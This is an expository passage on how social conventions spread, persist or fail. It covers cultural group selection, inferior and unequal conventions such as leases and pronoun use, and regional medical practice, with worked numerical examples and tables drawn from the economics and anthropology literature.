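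Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, set out three further requirements. Both norms must be stable once common. Imitation within groups must be strong compared with mixing between them, or the groups will blend. When people copy other groups, they must mainly copy neighbouring ones. Suppose 20% of observations are of other groups, and only one group in 50 follows A. If people observe all the other groups equally, the A group makes up 0.4% of what anyone outside it sees. If the groups form a ring and people observe only the two groups beside their own, it makes up 10% of what its neighbours see.

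Some group also has to adopt the better norm first. Boyd and colleagues suggest this can happen by luck, and imagine a lakeside village where a few low-status fishermen cooperate with each other. The weather changes, fish become the main source of protein, and people start copying the fishermen's cooperation along with their fishing. This shifts the village to the cooperative norm.

### When whole groups disappear

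A norm can also spread because groups without it break up and groups with it take over their land. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated how fast this could happen, using ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea. Depending on the region, about 2% to 31% of groups broke up each generation. They concluded that a beneficial norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

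A norm can take centuries to spread through the breakup and replacement of groups that lack it. Suppose a group without the norm has a 1.5% chance of breaking up each year, or 31% over 25 years, and a randomly chosen surviving group resettles its land. Starting from one group in 50, the norm takes about 400 years to reach 90% of groups. If the chance of breakup is only 10% over 25 years, it takes about 1,450 years. Boyd and colleagues used the 1.5% rate in a simulation to roughly match the New Guinea evidence.

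Copying can be much faster than extinction. If the payoff from A is 5 and 10% of observations are of a neighboring A group, the share of people following A in a B group passes 95% in the twelfth round. Even if people reconsider only once a year, the change takes 12 years. Extinction is too slow to explain changes within a few generations, though it could matter over the several thousand years in which large societies developed.

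Copying also lets a group combine good norms from different places. If one neighbouring group has a better rule about property and another has a better rule about marriage, the group can adopt both. When one group replaces another, the losing group's good norms may disappear along with its bad ones.

### The dispute over cultural group selection

Researchers call both processes cultural group selection, because norms spread or disappear depending on how well the groups that follow them do. Many have used it to explain why people cooperate with strangers on a large scale, and most of the controversy is about that explanation.

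Lehmann, Feldman and their colleagues published models in which altruism evolved less easily under cultural transmission than under gene-like inheritance. Boyd and colleagues reply that these models make imitation too weak to keep groups different. They simulated 500 groups of 100 people, half starting with one norm and half with the other, in which 2% of the people observed were outsiders. About 20% of the variation in behaviour remained between groups when imitation was weak, compared with about 80% when it was strong. The share under strong imitation stayed high even in very large groups.

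We need evidence to tell which assumption is more realistic. Boyd and colleagues point to peoples of a few thousand each who live a few kilometres apart but have strikingly different moral systems. This is good evidence that something keeps groups different, but not necessarily that imitation does.

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that larger and better-organised groups have often displaced others, but doubts the usual explanations of how groups stay different. Many early accounts relied on conformism, a tendency to copy the majority even when doing so leaves one worse off. In experiments, people more often copy whoever earns the most, which reduces cooperation when selfish people earn more. This objection is strong against theories of altruism but weak in the A/B game, where copying high earners keeps an A group at A and a B group at B.

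Smith's other main objection, that people evaluate norms and redesign them to suit themselves, also applies to coordination. A group that sees its neighbours prospering with A could hold a meeting and switch. The better norm would still spread, but through deliberate choice, and none of the conditions about thresholds and contact would apply. Norms can also differ from what people do. The Mukogodo of Kenya say that they prefer sons, but they invest more in their daughters, so a researcher who only asked them about their norms would wrongly conclude that they favour sons in practice.

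*Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* notes that researchers rarely observe cultural transmission directly outside the laboratory, and usually have to infer it from which groups adopt a practice. For example, fishing gangs can copy the radio antennas they see on other boats, but they can't see another gang's bookkeeping system, so a good one might spread only because gangs without one fail.

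### Why an inferior convention can last

Parents pass customs on to their children, but Belloc and Bowles (2013), in *The Persistence of Inferior Cultural-Institutional Conventions*, calculate that differences between populations would fade within a few generations if nothing else sustained them. A common alternative explanation is that powerful people protect bad arrangements that give them a larger share of a smaller total. They may even refuse a change that would benefit them, because everyone else can't credibly promise not to demand more afterwards.

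Belloc and Bowles show that bad arrangements can last without any such elite, when an institution and a culture support each other. In their simplified comparison of two car makers, Volkswagen's managers share decisions with a works council and its workers cooperate, while Fiat's managers give orders and its workers resist. Everyone does better at Volkswagen, but a Fiat manager who offered to share decisions with hostile workers would do worse than before, and so would a Fiat worker who cooperated with domineering managers.

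Suppose 20 workers and 20 managers meet in random pairs. Each person earns 4 if both sides are cooperative, 3 if both are adversarial, and nothing if they don't match. If everyone starts out adversarial, at least nine people on one side must depart from that convention in the same period for the other side to switch. In Belloc and Bowles's model, departures follow the log-linear rule described in the section on farm leases. With sensitivity to payoffs set so that people depart 4.7% of the time, the expected waits are as follows.

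| Version | Expected wait, in periods |
|---|---|
| As described | 4 million |
| Cooperation pays 6 instead of 4 | 21,000 |
| People are half as sensitive to payoffs | 90 |
| Twice as many people on each side | 8 trillion |
| All payoffs are 50% higher | 1.4 trillion |
| Workers always act together in four teams of five | 80 |

A better alternative shortens the wait, but only to 21,000 periods. More careful people wait longer because they make fewer of the mistakes that could move them to the better convention. Raising all the payoffs also lengthens the wait, since people then lose more by departing from the current convention. Belloc and Bowles therefore expect free trade, which raises earnings under both conventions, to delay the move to the better one.

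The last row is probably the most realistic, since people strike and protest together. It assumes that a whole team departs from the norm as readily as one person would. Belloc and Bowles mention the end of apartheid in South Africa, where firms and trade unions were working out the terms of a non-racial order years before the government released Nelson Mandela.

Beliefs about the past can also keep a bad norm in place. *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) models people who each live for two periods and play a coordination game with the generation before and the generation after. They have only private, imperfect information about what their predecessors did. History can fix cooperation at a high or low level when people look mainly to the past, but cooperation tends to drift back from either extreme when they look further ahead.

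A prominent person can break a norm of low cooperation, because everyone in later generations will see what that person did and expect others to have seen it too. An ordinary person's good example can't create this shared expectation. But prominent people may have the most to lose by breaking a norm. Young suggests that duelling lasted so long partly because it was entrenched among the upper classes, whose members were best placed to end it.

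### When conventions favour different people

In Young's model of bargaining, the terms that last are efficient and fairly equal. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) shows that this result can change if people break conventions on purpose.

In this example, the leases are those in the table at the start of this section, and landlords and tenants who propose different terms get nothing. If people depart from a lease by mistake, the easiest way to overturn the unequal lease is for a quarter of landlords to offer equal terms. The easiest way to overturn the equal lease is for 43% of tenants to accept unequal terms. The equal lease is therefore harder to dislodge, but each change begins with mistakes by the side that will lose from it. Hwang and colleagues find this implausible, since in their historical cases the people who challenged unequal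 conventions were usually those who stood to gain.

Now suppose people depart from the current lease only towards terms they prefer. The unequal lease ends once 57% of tenants depart from it, and the equal lease ends once 75% of landlords do. With ten of each, that is six tenants or eight landlords, so the equal lease still lasts longer. With 20 tenants and ten landlords, ending the unequal lease takes 12 tenants, so the unequal lease lasts longer. A larger group is at a disadvantage even if none of its members is tempted to free-ride, because 12 people are less likely than eight to depart at the same time by chance.

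This requires landlords to be very reluctant to offer equal terms. In Hwang and colleagues' model, people depart towards terms they prefer with probability ε and towards terms they like less with probability ε^ι, so a higher ι means departures are more deliberate. With many tenants, the unequal lease prevails only if ι is greater than a tenant's equal payoff divided by the unequal one, which is 3 here. In an experiment by Lim and Neary, people departed from their best reply 20.85% of the time when it was the option they liked less, and 2.25% of the time when it was the one they preferred. These rates correspond to an ι of about 2.4, which is too low for the unequal lease to prevail here but would be high enough if that lease paid tenants 1.5 instead of 1. Behaviour in one laboratory game is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that deliberate departures protect moderate inequality better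 than extreme inequality.

Unequal information can have the same effect as unequal group size. Suppose each landlord hears what 20 tenants have done, but each tenant hears what only five landlords have done. It then takes 12 tenants to persuade a landlord that equal terms are coming, but only four landlords to persuade a tenant that unequal terms are. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why unequal norms between men and women last even though the two groups are about the same size. Where men move about in public and women stay mostly at home, men see more of what women in general are doing than women see of what men are doing.

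When people deal only with those near them, change can be patchy. During the civil rights movement, lunch counters in some American cities desegregated while hotels there did not.

Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2017), in *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions*, apply these ideas to pronouns. In French, for example, a servant might say *vous* to a master who replied with *tu*. Unequal pronoun use was the norm in many Indo-European languages for at least 500 years, although egalitarians repeatedly challenged it.

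The theory fits pronouns better than some of Hwang and colleagues' other examples, such as segregated buses in the American South. Their game gives both sides a payoff of zero when they disagree, but a black passenger who refused to give up a seat risked arrest or violence, while a white passenger risked little. Law and force surely did much to keep that convention in place.

Like the workers who act in teams, tenants who can form a union escape much of the disadvantage of being numerous. The theory therefore applies best to large groups whose members can't easily organise.

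### When it helps for doctors to do the same thing

A convention can become more valuable because people follow it. In the regional differences in American medical practice mentioned earlier, such as how often doctors perform Caesarean sections or use stents, doctors tend to follow respected local colleagues more readily than published guidelines. Young points out that this conformity, though it may look harmful, can benefit patients if it makes their doctors more skilled at the usual treatment.

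Suppose 70 of a region's 100 patients are better suited to treatment X and 30 to treatment Y. The better-suited treatment is worth 10 to a patient and the other is worth 7. Practice with a treatment adds as much as 5 more, in proportion to the share of patients who receive it.

| Policy | Patients suited to X | Patients suited to Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets X | 15 each | 12 each | 1,410 |
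| Everyone gets the treatment that suits them | 13.5 each | 11.5 each | 1,290 |
| Everyone gets Y | 12 each | 15 each | 1,290 |

The total here is highest when everyone gets X. Even patients suited to Y do slightly better this way than if everyone got the treatment that suited them, because their doctors are so much better at X. If practice added at most 2 instead of 5, matching treatments to patients would be slightly better. Patients suited to Y might do better still if they could travel to a region that specialises in Y.

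But a region can specialise in the wrong treatment. If every patient is given Y, one suited to X has a payoff of 12, and would have only 10 if treated with X by a local doctor who had never practised it. No patient gains by asking for X, though the region would be better off if all its doctors learned it. Finding that patients in every region did best with the local treatment would therefore show that the doctors were skilled at it, but not that each region had picked the right treatment.

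### What can a convention's age tell us?

A convention's survival is fairly good evidence that people would lose by abandoning it alone, or at least expect to. It is much weaker evidence of what they would gain by abandoning it together, which is a separate quantity. In the A/B game, the first person to leave B loses 3, while everyone gains 1 if they all move to A together. If A's payoff were 10 instead of 4, everyone would gain 7 by moving together, but the first to leave B would still lose 3.

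How a convention ends can be more informative than how long it lasted. If people drop it as soon as they believe others will too, many probably had little attachment to it. If they keep it after a credible chance to change together, they may value it for itself, or some may benefit at the others' expense. Behaviour alone then can't settle whether the change would be an improvement, because that requires weighing the gains against the losses.

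A norm's spread from group to group is better evidence of its value than its survival, but how much better depends on how it spread. If it spread by conquest, that mainly shows that the winners were stronger. If neighbours copied it, the group they copied seemed to be doing well, but they may not have known which of that group's customs was responsible. For example, after the Second World War, some Pacific islanders built wooden control towers and drilled like American soldiers, hoping to become as rich as the Americans had been.
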